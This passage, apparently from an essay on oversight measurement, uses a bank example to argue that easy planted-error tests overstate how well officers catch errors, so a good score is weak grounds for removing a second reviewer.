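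Managers may object that these demands are unrealistic, and that an imperfect measure is better than none. This is often true. If the bank has never tested its officers, a rough planted-error test can show which branches to look at first, and a mistaken result leads to a few days of unnecessary training.

A misleading oversight score can be worse than no score if it leads a bank to remove another safeguard. Suppose the bank's officers stop 50 of 100 real errors, and a second reviewer stops 20 of the 50 they miss, so 30 get through. The bank then tests the officers with planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones, and they catch 85%. If the bank dismisses the second reviewer because of that score, 50 real errors get through instead of 30.

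A poor result on an easy test is also more informative than a good one. Officers who miss obvious planted errors will probably miss subtle real ones, but catching the obvious ones doesn't show that they would catch the rest. A bank with only a rough measure can therefore use a bad score as a reason to add a safeguard, but it needs much better evidence before removing one because of a good score.
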